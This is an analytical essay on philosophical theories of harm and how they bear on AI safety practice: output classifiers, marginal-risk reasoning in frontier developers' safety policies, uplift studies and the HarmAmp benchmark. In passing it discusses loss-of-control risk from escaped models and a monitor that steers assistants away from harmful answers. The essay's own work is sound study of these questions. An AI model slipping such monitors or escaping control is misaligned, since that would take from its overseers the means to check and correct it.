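Death is hard to explain as a bad condition, since a dead person may not be in any condition. In her earlier paper, Harman counts early death as a harm because a healthy life includes a normal human lifespan. This explains why death harms a young victim, but not why it harms a healthy 95-year-old, who has already lived longer than the normal span. Her later list simply includes "death", which covers both victims without explaining why. De Villiers-Botha replies that death harms those who disvalue it, as nearly all creatures do by instinct, and may not harm a terminally ill person who wants to die. A drawback of relying so heavily on people's own values is that smoking does not harm a smoker who values it, however bad it may be objectively.

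Lost goods are also a problem for this approach. Rabenberg discusses a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence and a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars, neither of whom ends up badly off. Shiffrin is willing to say that the billionaire suffers no harm, but Rabenberg finds this strange and thinks the harm is real, though slight. It is even harder to deny that the genius suffers harm. Setting a separate threshold for each part of a person's well-being, such as health, intelligence or friendship, would explain why a billionaire's broken leg is a harm, but not why the genius's loss of intelligence is, because her intelligence is still adequate.

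The opposite problem arises when someone improves a bad condition without curing it. Harman illustrates this with an eye operation, adapting an objection from Hanser's *Harming and Procreating*. A patient can hardly see, and the best a surgeon can do is give him blurred sight. Blurred sight is a bad state and the surgeon caused it, so the account seems to imply that the surgeon harmed him.

Harman replies that whether the surgeon harms the patient depends on how the operation works. If a laser cures the original defect and then damages the nerves, the surgeon has caused a new impairment and so has harmed the patient, though for good reason. If the surgeon only scrapes away some of the tissue blocking the light, the patient was already impaired, so the surgeon did not cause the impairment and need not have harmed him.

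But suppose an angry man in a bar hits someone with a broken bottle and makes the victim's already poor eyesight worse. He didn't cause his victim to be impaired either. To count this as harm, Harman adds that one harms someone by causing them to be in a bad state rather than a better one. This gives the right answer, but only by comparing two states, much as Bontly's version of the causal account does. Harman can keep her original list for the blind child, since she offers each condition as sufficient for harming and none as necessary, but she can't claim to have explained all harm without comparison.

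Rabenberg thinks the first reply fails in any case. Suppose you have lost an arm and someone conjures up a new one that hurts when you raise it and often goes numb. Having this mediocre arm is a new condition and a bad one, so Harman's list implies that your benefactor harmed you, which is hard to believe.

The size of a harm is also hard to define without a comparison. Suppose we call any level of well-being below 50 a bad condition and measure harm by the distance below 50. A picture that lowers a cheerful colleague's well-being from 80 to 55 then does no harm. A picture that lowers an unhappy colleague's from 45 to 40 leaves them with a harm of 10, although the picture caused only half of it. We can correct both figures by taking each colleague's earlier level into account, but that is a comparison.

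### Unruh's hybrid

Unruh accepts that some harms are losses and others are simply bad conditions. The fixed threshold in her formula is a neutral level, where life is going neither well nor badly. The comparison with the past applies only to well-being above that level.

If we treat 50 as neutral, the colleague who drops from 80 to 55 suffers harm because of the loss, and the one at 40 suffers harm because 40 is below neutral. Missing out on something good is not a harm. If Ann stops Bob from buying what would have been a winning lottery ticket, Bob is neither badly off nor worse off than before. Unruh says Ann has prevented him from receiving a benefit, which may be objectionable even though he suffers no harm.

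Unruh argues that the two parts form one theory, though they can look like two joined by "or", because both describe an adverse effect on how someone's life is actually going. On this view, the lottery ticket has no such effect, since it affects only how Bob's life compares with one he might have had. The same condition can also be harmful under one part and beneficial under the other. If a potion eases Cinderella's toothache without ending it, she is in a harmed state because her tooth still hurts and in a benefited state because it hurts less.

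As a first approximation, Unruh measures a loss by multiplying its size by how long it lasts, so a drop of 50 points for 10 years counts as 500. She warns against adding such losses to the good or bad that remains. Suppose that zero is neutral, Ann has fallen from 15 to 5, and Bob has always been at −5. Adding Ann's loss (−10) to the 5 she still has gives −5, the same as Bob, even though her life is going well and his is not.

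*Unruh's Hybrid Account of Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) raises two objections, which *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2024) sets out and answers.

The first concerns temporary benefits. Cesar's well-being is at zero and will stay there unless he takes a pill, which would raise it to 10 for a year and then leave it at 1 for the remaining 20 years of his life. When the boost ends, he is worse off than he was a moment earlier, so by Unruh's account he suffers harm. Multiplying the size of each change by its duration gives a benefit of 10 and a harm of 180, even though Cesar obviously ought to take the pill.

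Unruh replies that her account is about suffering harm, not about what does the harming. Cesar suffers harm when his well-being drops, but the pill doesn't cause the drop, any more than a painkiller causes the headache that returns when it wears off. This seems right about the pill. For the figure of 180, Unruh says that in some contexts the right comparison is with an earlier time, here the moment before Cesar took the pill. This comparison is sensible for Cesar, but someone has to choose which past moment to use, and the size of the harm depends on that choice.

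The other objection is that the dead have no level of well-being, so death doesn't leave the victim at a bad level or a lower one. Unruh offers several answers. Perhaps death only prevents benefits, and we call it a harm loosely because killing is so seriously wrong. Perhaps a life about to end is already worse because it has lost its prospects. Or perhaps death belongs on a list like Harman's. The second answer is the most promising. The first implies that an assassin does the victim no harm, strictly speaking, which few people will accept, and the third doesn't explain what is bad about death.

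In *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討*, a critical study in Japanese, Honma argues that Unruh's replies fail. Honma adds that the hybrid account doesn't give a unified explanation of harm and has to allow cases where it is indeterminate whether anyone is harmed.

### Scoring the output alone

The difference between the two requests doesn't matter on any of these accounts, provided that the picture affects the colleague in the same way. Whether another tool would have produced the picture anyway also makes no difference to the colleague's condition.

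Many safety tests judge outputs similarly. A classifier scores the picture, and the testers compare the score with a fixed limit without looking at the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues used this sort of standard to measure what share of a generator's pictures were unsafe. With a limit of 0.5, the degrading picture fails whichever of the two requests produced it, and a toned-down version that scored 0.6 would fail too. The developers could not defend the toned-down version as a partial cure, like the eye operation, because the colleague had no bad condition to improve until the user tried to create one.

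A limit of this kind is easy to apply, and a user can't get round it by pointing out that they asked for the picture. But it also catches outputs meant only to report something nasty. A faithful translation of a threat may score as high as the threat. A news story that quotes a racist speech may also score high, as may a summary of a massacre for a history class. If 0.5 is a strict limit, the system has to refuse all of them or soften them, and softening the account of the massacre makes it worse as history.

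The theories of Shiffrin, Harman and de Villiers-Botha are about people, so they aren't to blame for this. De Villiers-Botha points out that a movie can be bad without being bad for anyone. A harm score is closer to a judgment of the movie than of its effect on anyone. The summary of the massacre might score 0.8 and leave every student who reads it better informed and no worse in any other way. Conversely, a message that gives someone's new address to a violent former partner contains no abusive language, and a text classifier might score it at 0.05, but it could put that person in a terrible condition.

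Scoring outputs alone therefore ignores the alternatives, as the non-comparative account does, but it also ignores the condition anyone is left in, which is central to that account. It also leaves out the second half of Harman's view, which is that a harm gives us a strong reason against an action, and we then have to ask whether anything justifies it. Developers could treat a high score as a reason to look for a justification before the system releases the output. Someone who reads a translated threat against them may be badly frightened, but they can also go to the police, and Harman allows us to harm a person in order to spare that same person something worse. The degrading picture doesn't spare the colleague anything worse. The user may enjoy it enormously, but Harman denies that benefits to one person can in general justify severely harming another.

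## When someone or something else would have supplied the harm

Suppose the user who wants a degrading picture of the colleague could get it from either of two image generators. Of the four positions, only the counterfactual comparative account treats the second generator as relevant, and it reduces the harm done by the first from 50 points to 0.

This matters in practice because safeguards cost money, and a company may not want to pay for one that only drives people to a competitor.

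### Harm that nobody does alone

Now suppose the user asks both generators and sends both pictures round the office. Either picture alone would have taken the colleague's well-being from 80 to 30, and the two together also leave it at 30. This is overdetermination, in which several events occur and each alone would have been enough for the same outcome. In preemption, as with Batman's heart attack, the backup never acts. Both are problems for the counterfactual account. If we take away either picture, the colleague is still at 30 because of the other, so the account implies that neither picture did any harm, even though the colleague has lost 50 points.

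The philosopher Neil Feit applies the test to the events together. If neither picture had been shared, the colleague would still be at 80, so the two pictures together caused 50 points of harm, even though neither caused any alone. Philosophers call this plural harm.

The answer is harder to accept in cases of preemption. If the second generator was available but the user never needed it, the group that did the harm has to include something like the second company's decision to offer a generator without a filter. Although it seems odd to blame the colleague's bad week partly on a product nobody used, that decision is why a refusal by the first generator would have been useless.

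There also has to be a limit on which events count as part of a group. The colleague would have been better off if neither picture had been shared and it hadn't rained that day, but the rain did no harm. The obvious rule is to count only the smallest group of events whose absence would have helped.

That rule causes trouble in a kind of case that Alastair Norcross introduced, where the same person is behind both the harm and the backup. Immerman discusses one in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. A man named Knight loses his temper with a philosopher and chokes him. Without the anger management classes he has been taking, Knight would have torn the philosopher's arms off. The choking did no harm by the ordinary test, because if Knight hadn't choked him, he would have done something worse. The philosopher would have been unhurt if neither the choking nor Knight's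 anger had occurred, but removing the anger is enough to leave him unhurt. The smallest group is therefore the anger alone, so the rule leaves the choking out of the explanation of how the philosopher was harmed.

Immerman instead proposes comparing an act with doing nothing. The act harms someone if that person would have been better off had the agent done nothing. If Knight had done nothing, the philosopher would have gone home in peace, so the choking harmed him. Now suppose you cheer up a sad friend with kind words, when you would otherwise have bought her a meal that cheered her up even more. The ordinary counterfactual test counts your kind words as a harm, but Immerman's proposal doesn't, because they left her better off than if you had done nothing.

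Other philosophers have also tried to repair the counterfactual account, and Immerman objects to each attempt. Hanna compares an act with what would have happened if the agent had not acted on the same basic intention. Without the intention to hurt, Knight would presumably have left the philosopher alone. But if Knight also believed that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character, and would have done that instead, Hanna's version implies that the choking was harmless. Fred Feldman argues that the fact that Knight attacked the philosopher was bad for him, but the fact that Knight choked him was not. This identifies a harm, but it implies that the choking wasn't one. For Klocksiem, the relevant alternative depends on the context. Immerman replies that we still think the choking was harmful even though the story specifies what Knight would otherwise have done.

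Immerman's own account doesn't help when the backup is another person. Suppose two rival gangs each order a member to kill the same politician, and one gangster shoots first, knowing that the other will if he doesn't. The politician would have died either way, so on this account the shooting did him no harm. Immerman accepts this conclusion. He compares the case to pushing a pedestrian out of the way of one car and into the path of another that kills her. She would have died anyway, and he thinks it seems wrong to say the push harmed her.

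The comparison isn't decisive, because a supporter of the causal account can say that the push harmed the pedestrian by leading to her death, and that nobody should blame the rescuer. Fault and harm are separate questions, as Perry and Hanna argued about Feinberg's definition.

When several people act, Immerman also lets us ask what would have happened if none of them had acted. In one of his cases, a gangster drugs a witness and a partner then stabs the witness to death. Each act spared the witness a more painful death, but the witness would have lived if neither gangster had acted. Like Feit, Immerman concludes that the acts were harmful as a set. He leaves open whether each act in a harmful set is itself harmful, and how to divide the harm among the acts.

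Johansson and Risberg are more pessimistic. In a 2019 paper that Immerman quotes, they examine several repairs to the counterfactual account and find that the preemption problem tends to come back even in versions built to avoid it. They take this as a reason to give up the account.

Immerman's comparison usefully distinguishes a company's own products from other people's. Suppose a user makes the picture with a company's new generator, but would otherwise have used the company's old one. If the company had done nothing, neither generator would exist, so it can't excuse the new one by pointing to the old one. But if the old generator belonged to a rival, the company could say that it made no difference.

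### Marginal risk

Companies have to choose safeguards before anyone has been harmed, so they compare risks rather than outcomes. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define marginal risk as the difference in risk from a baseline, and absolute risk as the total. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their total probability with much confidence.

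The baseline might be what people can do unaided, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models that people can already use. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which kind they use.

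The choice can decide whether a company notices a growing danger. Suppose five models come out one after another, each raising the yearly chance of some disaster by 2 percentage points, and each company will release a model only if it adds no more than 5 points.

| Release | Points added, post-AI baseline | Points added, pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 6 |
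| Fourth | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 2 | 10 |

Each company is right that its own model added only 2 points compared with the models already available, which is well within the limit. But compared with a world without any of these models, the total is over the limit by the third release and reaches 10 points by the fifth. This can happen because the limit applies to each release separately, not to the total.

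A sixth company might then release an equally dangerous model for people who would otherwise use the fifth company's. The sixth company's model adds 10 points measured against the pre-AI baseline and 0 against the post-AI baseline. The risk would stay at 10 points if only one of the two companies withdrew its model, but would fall to 8 if both did. The same was true of the two pictures sent round the office, where only removing both would have spared the colleague.

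*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be valuable, but warns that relying on that comparison alone could easily lead to exponential growth in the total risk. The growth in the table is linear, but it would be exponential if companies allowed each release to raise the existing risk by a fixed percentage. Ten releases that each raised it by 20% would multiply it by about six.

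According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries check whether the risk left after safety measures meets a preset standard. AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk instead, and when the baseline shifts, total risk can rise without anyone detecting it.

One developer's marginal risk can also look small because the other developers are so likely to cause a catastrophe themselves. In the comments on a blog post titled *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argues that there are only three to ten leading developers, so the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% with all three developers and 1 − 0.2² = 96% with only two. Each developer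 adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If the other two were perfectly safe, the same developer would add 80 points.

Despite these examples, marginal risk is a useful measure of what one decision would change. But a company that knows only this can't tell whether the total risk is tolerable.

### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks (those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

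Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Its original 2023 policy had allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the authorities.

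OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 rules out deploying a highly capable model until the company has sufficiently minimized its risks. Williams and colleagues quote a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases such a model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

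Meta's February 2025 framework came closest to the counterfactual account. A model reached the critical threshold only if some catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is a but-for test, and such tests have trouble with overdetermined harms. If two companies release equally dangerous models, the scenario could still occur if either model were removed, so neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

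Some of these policies have since changed. Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer includes the clause about lowering safeguards, but the reasoning behind that clause now shapes the whole document. The policy describes a "collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if the careful ones paused. It therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to following those recommendations alone.

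The new policy also makes this kind of argument harder to use without disclosing it. Anthropic promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high but justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and protections, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe any benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the decision.

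Some of Anthropic's promises also depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing highly capable models, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, and will delay if it has to. The first promise makes sense on the counterfactual account, because a delay by the leader prevents harm that nobody else is about to supply. The second no longer applies if even one relevant competitor can't make that case. Anthropic makes a weaker commitment to strongly consider pausing in other situations.

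In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so the clause about rivals may change. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described new safety practices and said that the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

Both companies use fixed baselines for some of their most important thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, defines one threshold by whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline world whose best AI models are those of 2023.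 A competitor's release can't shift either baseline, but it can still affect what a company decides to do after a model crosses the threshold.

### Would the safeguard change anything?

The argument for considering competitors is that a safeguard that would prevent no harm costs the company money and benefits no one. The costs can be large. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Safeguards also inconvenience honest users, and a company that spends heavily on useless ones has less to spend on useful ones.

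*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a similar argument for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If such a model only replicates what people can already get easily elsewhere, it adds little risk. The framework therefore recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier. But it adds that a comparison on the day of release doesn't show how much harm the model could do later. A competitor might tighten its safeguards the next month, and nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

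How much harm a safeguard prevents depends on what blocked users do next. In the earlier example, the expected harm from the harmful request was 45 points. Suppose that 60% of the users whose requests a generator refuses would get an equally degrading picture elsewhere and use it in the same way, while the rest would give up. A refusal then prevents 0.4 × 45 = 18 points of expected harm. A company could claim that the refusal makes no difference only if it believed that every refused user would succeed elsewhere.

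Williams and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. People with bad intentions may not know which competing model would help them. Switching may be difficult, especially if it means running an open-weight model on their own hardware. And two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone, so a second unguarded model could add risk even though the first is already available.

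Accidental harm is different, because the user who asked for a beach picture wasn't looking for a degrading one and wouldn't have gone to another tool to get it. Suppose two companies each receive a million beach prompts a month, and a generator without good safeguards gets one in a thousand badly wrong. If one company drops its safeguards, there are about 1,000 degrading pictures a month. If the other follows, there are about 2,000, and the second company can't say that its rival would have produced the additional 1,000 anyway. Williams and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that give dangerous health advice or worsen users' mental health, where the harm grows with the number of people exposed.

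The risk of losing control of an AI system adds up in a similar way. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, two such models, acting independently, have a 1.99% chance between them. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* asks whether other fields reason about marginal risk like this. It gives the hypothetical example of a laboratory doing dangerous research on viruses, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Other fields do sometimes seem to reason this way. Williams and colleagues note that biologists may consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus, though under strict regulation. European transport rules also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to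 be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

Even a company that reasons correctly needs to know how capable a rival's model is and how well that model's protections work, and rivals may keep both secret. Companies find it hard to assess even their own models. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still trying to determine whether the model needed them. A company under commercial pressure may also be tempted to overestimate a competitor's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards, since either mistake would justify saving money.

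The deeper objection is that each developer can say the others would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues compare the developers to the owners of five asbestos mines where the same man works over his career. Exposure at any two of the mines would give him a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that protecting him at their mine would have made no difference, because he would still have breathed the dust at the other four, and by this reasoning no owner has to protect him. Some courts would hold every owner liable anyway, and some legal systems drop the but-for test when several parties contribute to the harm.

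OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival deals with only part of this problem. If the most careless developer's safeguards rate 2 out of 10, a company can cut its own from 8 to 3 and still keep the promise. If several companies do this, the most careless developer ends up setting the standard for all of them.

The defense is still right that one mine owner can't save the worker alone. The owners therefore need to act together, which is roughly Anthropic's argument for regulating the whole industry. That doesn't entitle any of them to treat the others' negligence as permission. The counterfactual test is useful to a company choosing between two uses of the same money, provided that its guess about competitors is right. But it is a poor way to divide responsibility afterwards, because it assigns every owner a zero share of responsibility for the worker's death.

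### Measuring uplift

Much of this argument depends on how much better people can do something harmful with a model than without it, which researchers call uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to measure it. The baseline is what a person can do without the system, as in the study of experts working unaided, but here success at the task is the bad outcome.

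They recommend at least three groups. In the first, people work without AI but with ordinary tools such as a search engine. In the second, the AI system works alone. In the third, people work with the system, through the same interface that they would have in real life. The main measure is the uplift ratio,

U = HAI / H

where HAI is how well people do with the system and H is how well they do without it. Suppose 10 of 100 people complete a task unaided and 30 of 100 complete it with the system. The uplift ratio is 30/10 = 3.

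The AI-only group shows where the improvement comes from. Vaccaro and colleagues define a second ratio, which divides HAI by the score of people alone or of the system alone, whichever is higher. If the system alone succeeds in 25 of 100 attempts, this ratio is 30/25 = 1.2, so most of the improvement came from the system and the people mainly passed on its answers.

The size of the uplift depends on which tools the group without the model can use. If 28 of 100 people could complete the task with a rival model, the ratio against that baseline would be 30/28, or about 1.07, rather than 3. Even a search engine is no longer a clean pre-AI baseline, because many now put AI-written answers above their results.

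A ratio can also hide how many successes a model adds. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 5% has an uplift of 5, while one that raises it from 20% to 80% has an uplift of 4. But the first adds 4 successes per 100 attempts, and the second adds 60. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies around the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give 5 as an example. If 5 were the cutoff for concern, the second model would fall below it.

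If nobody succeeds without the system and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has given people an entirely new ability, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. The result could also be due to chance. If 1% of people can do the task unaided, there is a 37% chance that nobody in an unaided group of 100 will succeed.

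In these studies, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting an uplift large enough to matter. They also say that finding no significant difference shouldn't by itself count as evidence of safety, and that researchers should separately test whether any effect is too small to matter. They say existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have too few participants, lack necessary comparison groups or use methods too different to compare.

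Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make weapons, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking first whether performance on a safe task predicts performance on other, similar tasks. They give explaining more than 25% of the variation in results as an example of a strong enough prediction. That is a modest standard for a decision about catastrophic risk, since it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

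HarmAmp, which Guo and colleagues built to study harm amplification in conversations, starts from a similar idea but measures something else. It has 878 scenarios, 432 with a malicious user and 446 with a harmless one. The researchers kept a malicious scenario only if the harmful result would require meaningful help beyond what a web search or standard reference work provides. A language model did this screening, and the researchers checked its decisions.

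Another language model then plays the user, and a classifier decides whether the assistant produced something harmful. The harm score is the percentage of malicious conversations in which the assistant did so. On 132 test scenarios, the score was 86.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, 42.4% for Qwen3-4B and 14.4% for GPT-5-mini.

These figures show how often an assistant gives harmful help, but not how much the user gains from it. The test has no comparison group attempting the same tasks with a search engine, so it provides no H to divide by. The screening gives some reason to think the help would matter, but it relies on a judgment about each scenario rather than a measurement of what people could do. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can't capture the full variety of real ones, and suggest further studies with people of different skill levels.

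Guo and colleagues also tested a monitor that watches a conversation and steers the assistant away from harmful answers. With the monitor, GPT-5-mini's harm score fell from 14.4% to 0.8%, or from 19 of the 132 conversations to 1. How much harm that would prevent depends on what the user would otherwise have used. If the alternative is a web search, the monitor could prevent harm in all 18 conversations it made safe. But Llama-3.1-8B is free to download, and without the monitor it gave harmful help in 114 of the 132 conversations. If its help is as good as GPT-5-mini's, which the harm score doesn't measure, a determined user could often get the same help from it.

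## Whether silence, refusal or normal practice is the right comparison

After a refusal, a user might turn to a web search or a rival model. The system also had alternatives to its actual reply, which were to stay silent, refuse, or answer as a competent professional would. Whether the reply did any harm can depend on which of these we compare it with.

The same difficulty arises in Ben Bradley's example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, so on the counterfactual comparative account Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, because merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them. This is the omission problem. Unless the account can limit which omissions count as harm, it implies that nearly everyone harms nearly everyone else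 all the time, since we could almost always have given them some money.

### Three replies and a distinction

Hanna points out that the account applies to events. If Batman has $100 and never thinks of giving it to Robin, arguably nothing has happened, so no event can count as harmful. In a 2018 reply, De Villiers-Botha objects that this favors the thoughtless. Suppose Batman sees Robin drowning and it doesn't occur to him to help. By Hanna's reasoning, he has done Robin no harm, while a slightly kinder Batman who considered a rescue and decided against it may have harmed him greatly.

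In Hanna's next case, Batman thinks about giving Robin the Batmobile and decides not to. Without that decision, Batman might have gone on dithering. Robin would then have no Batmobile either way, so the decision didn't make him worse off. De Villiers-Botha replies that dithering wouldn't leave Robin any better off than the gift would, but Hanna needs to show only that Robin would have been no better off without the decision. Her other objection is harder to answer. The verdict depends on which alternative is the closest one, and Hanna gives no method for working that out.

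In the golf clubs case itself, Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin by preventing the gift, and prevented it only by getting Batman to change his mind. Batman's change of mind had the same effect on Robin, so it harmed him too, if only a little. Preventing a benefit can be a harm. If you are bringing someone medicine they need to survive and a thief takes it from you, the thief harms the patient.

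De Villiers-Botha removes the Joker from the story. Batman buys the clubs, changes his mind by himself and keeps them, which is an ordinary failure to benefit someone. Hanna can still say that the effect on Robin is the same. But anyone who is sure that Batman did no harm can conclude from this that the Joker did none either. Hanna allows for this and suggests that such people could count only losses above a certain size as harm. That threshold would exclude the golf clubs, but not a withheld gift of a fortune.

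Justin Klocksiem's answer in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* depends on how close the better outcome was. Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. We tend to call an intervention a harm if it stops Jughead from getting a hat he was about to get, but we call an omission a failure to benefit if he would have needed an intervention to get the hat. Klocksiem thinks Archie only failed to benefit Jughead, since he was never really going to part with the hat. Hanna agrees that this may be so if Archie is selfish. But Archie might have fully intended to give Jughead the hat, and kept it only because a fashion critic mocked it and he began to worry that Jughead wouldn't like it. In that case, the account again implies that he harmed Jughead.

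Klocksiem tried again in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) by distinguishing the existence of a harm from an agent's responsibility for it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this distinction in *Doing Harm*. Even if the distinction shows that Batman isn't responsible for a harm, it still seems to imply that Robin was harmed, although he is in exactly the position he was in before Batman went shopping.

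An account of harm can't simply exempt omissions, either. De Villiers-Botha notes that a well-off person who refuses a starving person a life-saving meal may well be harming them. The account needs a way to distinguish harmful omissions, such as refusing the meal, from harmless ones, such as not giving someone golf clubs.

### Default actions and default utilities

Beckers and colleagues draw this line with the default utility, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as a harm. Nothing in the story suggests that Robin is entitled to golf clubs, so his default is life without them, and Batman did not harm him. In their second version of the story, Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him new clubs at the start of every season. Now the default is plausibly that Robin gets the clubs, so Batman harms him by keeping them.

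The same goes for a customer who considers leaving a tip but keeps the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, Beckers and colleagues think it natural to say that the customer harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, there is no harm. Both waiters miss out on the same money because of the same decision, so the difference comes entirely from the default.

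*Counterfactual harm* uses a default action instead of a default utility. This gives the same results here if tipping is the default in one country and not in the other. The two methods give different results for a doctor who follows the guidelines. Suppose a patient's well-being is 70 out of 100. The doctor prescribes the recommended drug, which would normally raise it to 90, but the patient has a very rare allergic reaction and falls to 40. If following the guidelines is the default action, we compare what the doctor did with itself, and the harm is 40 − 40 = 0. With a default utility of 70, the harm is 70 − 40 = 30. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident, and this seems right.

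We could also get 30 by making no treatment the default action, but then a doctor who withheld the drug from a patient it would have cured would count as doing no harm. Whichever action we choose as the default has a harm of zero by definition, so the choice is safe only if that action can't hurt anyone. With a default utility of 70, withholding the cure also counts as harmless, because the patient stays at 70.

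Both kinds of default can also be abused when they follow normal practice. Beckers and colleagues describe an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall but occasionally misses an operable tumor. One such patient dies, and the hospital and the family agree that a human reader would probably have saved them. The hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so the family should compare the death only with outcomes that could have happened under that policy. Under that comparison, the hospital's choice to use the system can never count as harming the patient. Similarly, if custom determines what people can expect and every customer in a town cheats the waiters, a cheated waiter has received what is normal there and would not count as harmed.

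### Which alternatives are relevant

Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* keeps the counterfactual comparison but limits the acts to which it directly applies. Its main example is Arya, who has a painful disease and must take one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her. One blue drug would ease her symptoms but leave her with a life not worth living, and the other would do nothing, leaving her even worse off. Arya doesn't know which drug does what. She likes blue, so she takes the first blue drug, and would otherwise have taken the second. On the counterfactual account, the drug benefited her, although she could have taken the cure.

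On Thieme's view, we should compare taking a blue drug with taking the red one, rather than compare taking that particular blue drug with not taking it. Red and blue are the relevant alternatives because they settle whether Arya's life is close enough to the best available to be worth wanting, a question the choice raises for her. An outcome is close enough if the person's wellbeing in it is closer to the best available than to the worst. Only the red drug leads to such an outcome. Taking a blue drug leaves Arya worse off than she would otherwise have been, so it harms her. Taking that particular blue drug therefore harms her too, since it is one way of taking a blue drug.

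The account also handles some of the cases of backup harm that were a problem for the counterfactual account. In one, Jill punches a film star and wrecks his career, but would otherwise have shot him dead. The relevant alternatives are attacking him and leaving him alone, so the punch harmed him. In another, Al Capone shoots a rival while setting off a bomb that would have killed the man anyway. The relevant alternatives are killing the rival by either method and doing neither, so the shooting was harmful.

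Thieme's treatment of a fund manager called Claire is less convincing. Claire can hold her investments and continue to do very well, buy shares in company X and take a slight loss, or buy shares in either of two other companies and ruin her life. She buys shares in X, and Thieme concludes that this benefits her because a slight loss is much more like the best outcome than like ruin.

But if the two ruinous companies didn't exist, buying X would be the worst thing she could do, and by the same definition it would harm her. Her loss is the same in both cases, even if she was never tempted by the other two companies. Thieme admits that "close enough" is vague and that reasonable people may draw the line in different places. The dependence on other options is a separate problem. An agent nearly always has some terrible option available, and on this account that option can make a mediocre choice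 count as a benefit.

### Doing without a correct alternative

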